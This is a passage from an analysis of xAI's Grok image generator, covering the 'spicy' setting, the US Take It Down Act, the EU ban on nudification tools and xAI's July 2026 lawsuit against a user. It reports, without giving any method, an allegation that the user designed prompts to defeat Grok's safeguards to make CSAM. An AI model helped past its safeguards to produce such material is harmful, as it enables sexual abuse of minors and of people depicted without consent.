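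The document is still useful evidence about motive. By mid-2026 everyone at SpaceX must have known what the spicy setting might lead to, and the company still offered it, saying it gave users "greater flexibility and control". SpaceX had apparently decided the feature was worth the risk. The document does not show what xAI believed when it first released the setting in August 2025.

### New laws

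The US Take It Down Act does more to deter people from spreading NCII than from making it. Its criminal ban has applied since May 2025 and its 48-hour removal rule since May 2026. X must follow the removal rule because it hosts pictures, but the Act places no equivalent duty on chatbot providers to refuse requests for pictures delivered privately to one user. The Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so most bikini edits fall outside it.

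The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. It applies to the tools themselves, so regulators can act before anyone publishes a picture. In the two-company example, the ban would hold every company that sells in Europe to the same rule, if regulators enforce it. It is too new for anyone to know whether they will.

### xAI's suit against a user

xAI's own legal action shows whom it holds responsible. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, alleging that he had used Grok to make CSAM. This was apparently the first time an AI company had sued a user over what its own system produced, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI accused him of breaking its terms of service and designing prompts to defeat its safeguards. It asked for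 damages and a permanent court order against him.

Baltimore takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that Grok creates the pictures because the user supplies only a short request. This is partly a legal strategy. US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but that protection is weaker if the company's own product made the picture.

A court could reasonably hold both the user and the company responsible. Someone who asks for CSAM commits a serious wrong even if the product makes it easy, but the user's intent to do harm doesn't rule out negligence by the company. xAI's argument is strongest when a user has worked hard to get around a good filter, and few people needed to do that in January 2026.

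Suing users may deter some of them, especially those who thought they were anonymous. But it does little to change xAI's incentives, because the company still gains the users that weak safeguards attract and pays for the harm only if it loses the lawsuits against it.
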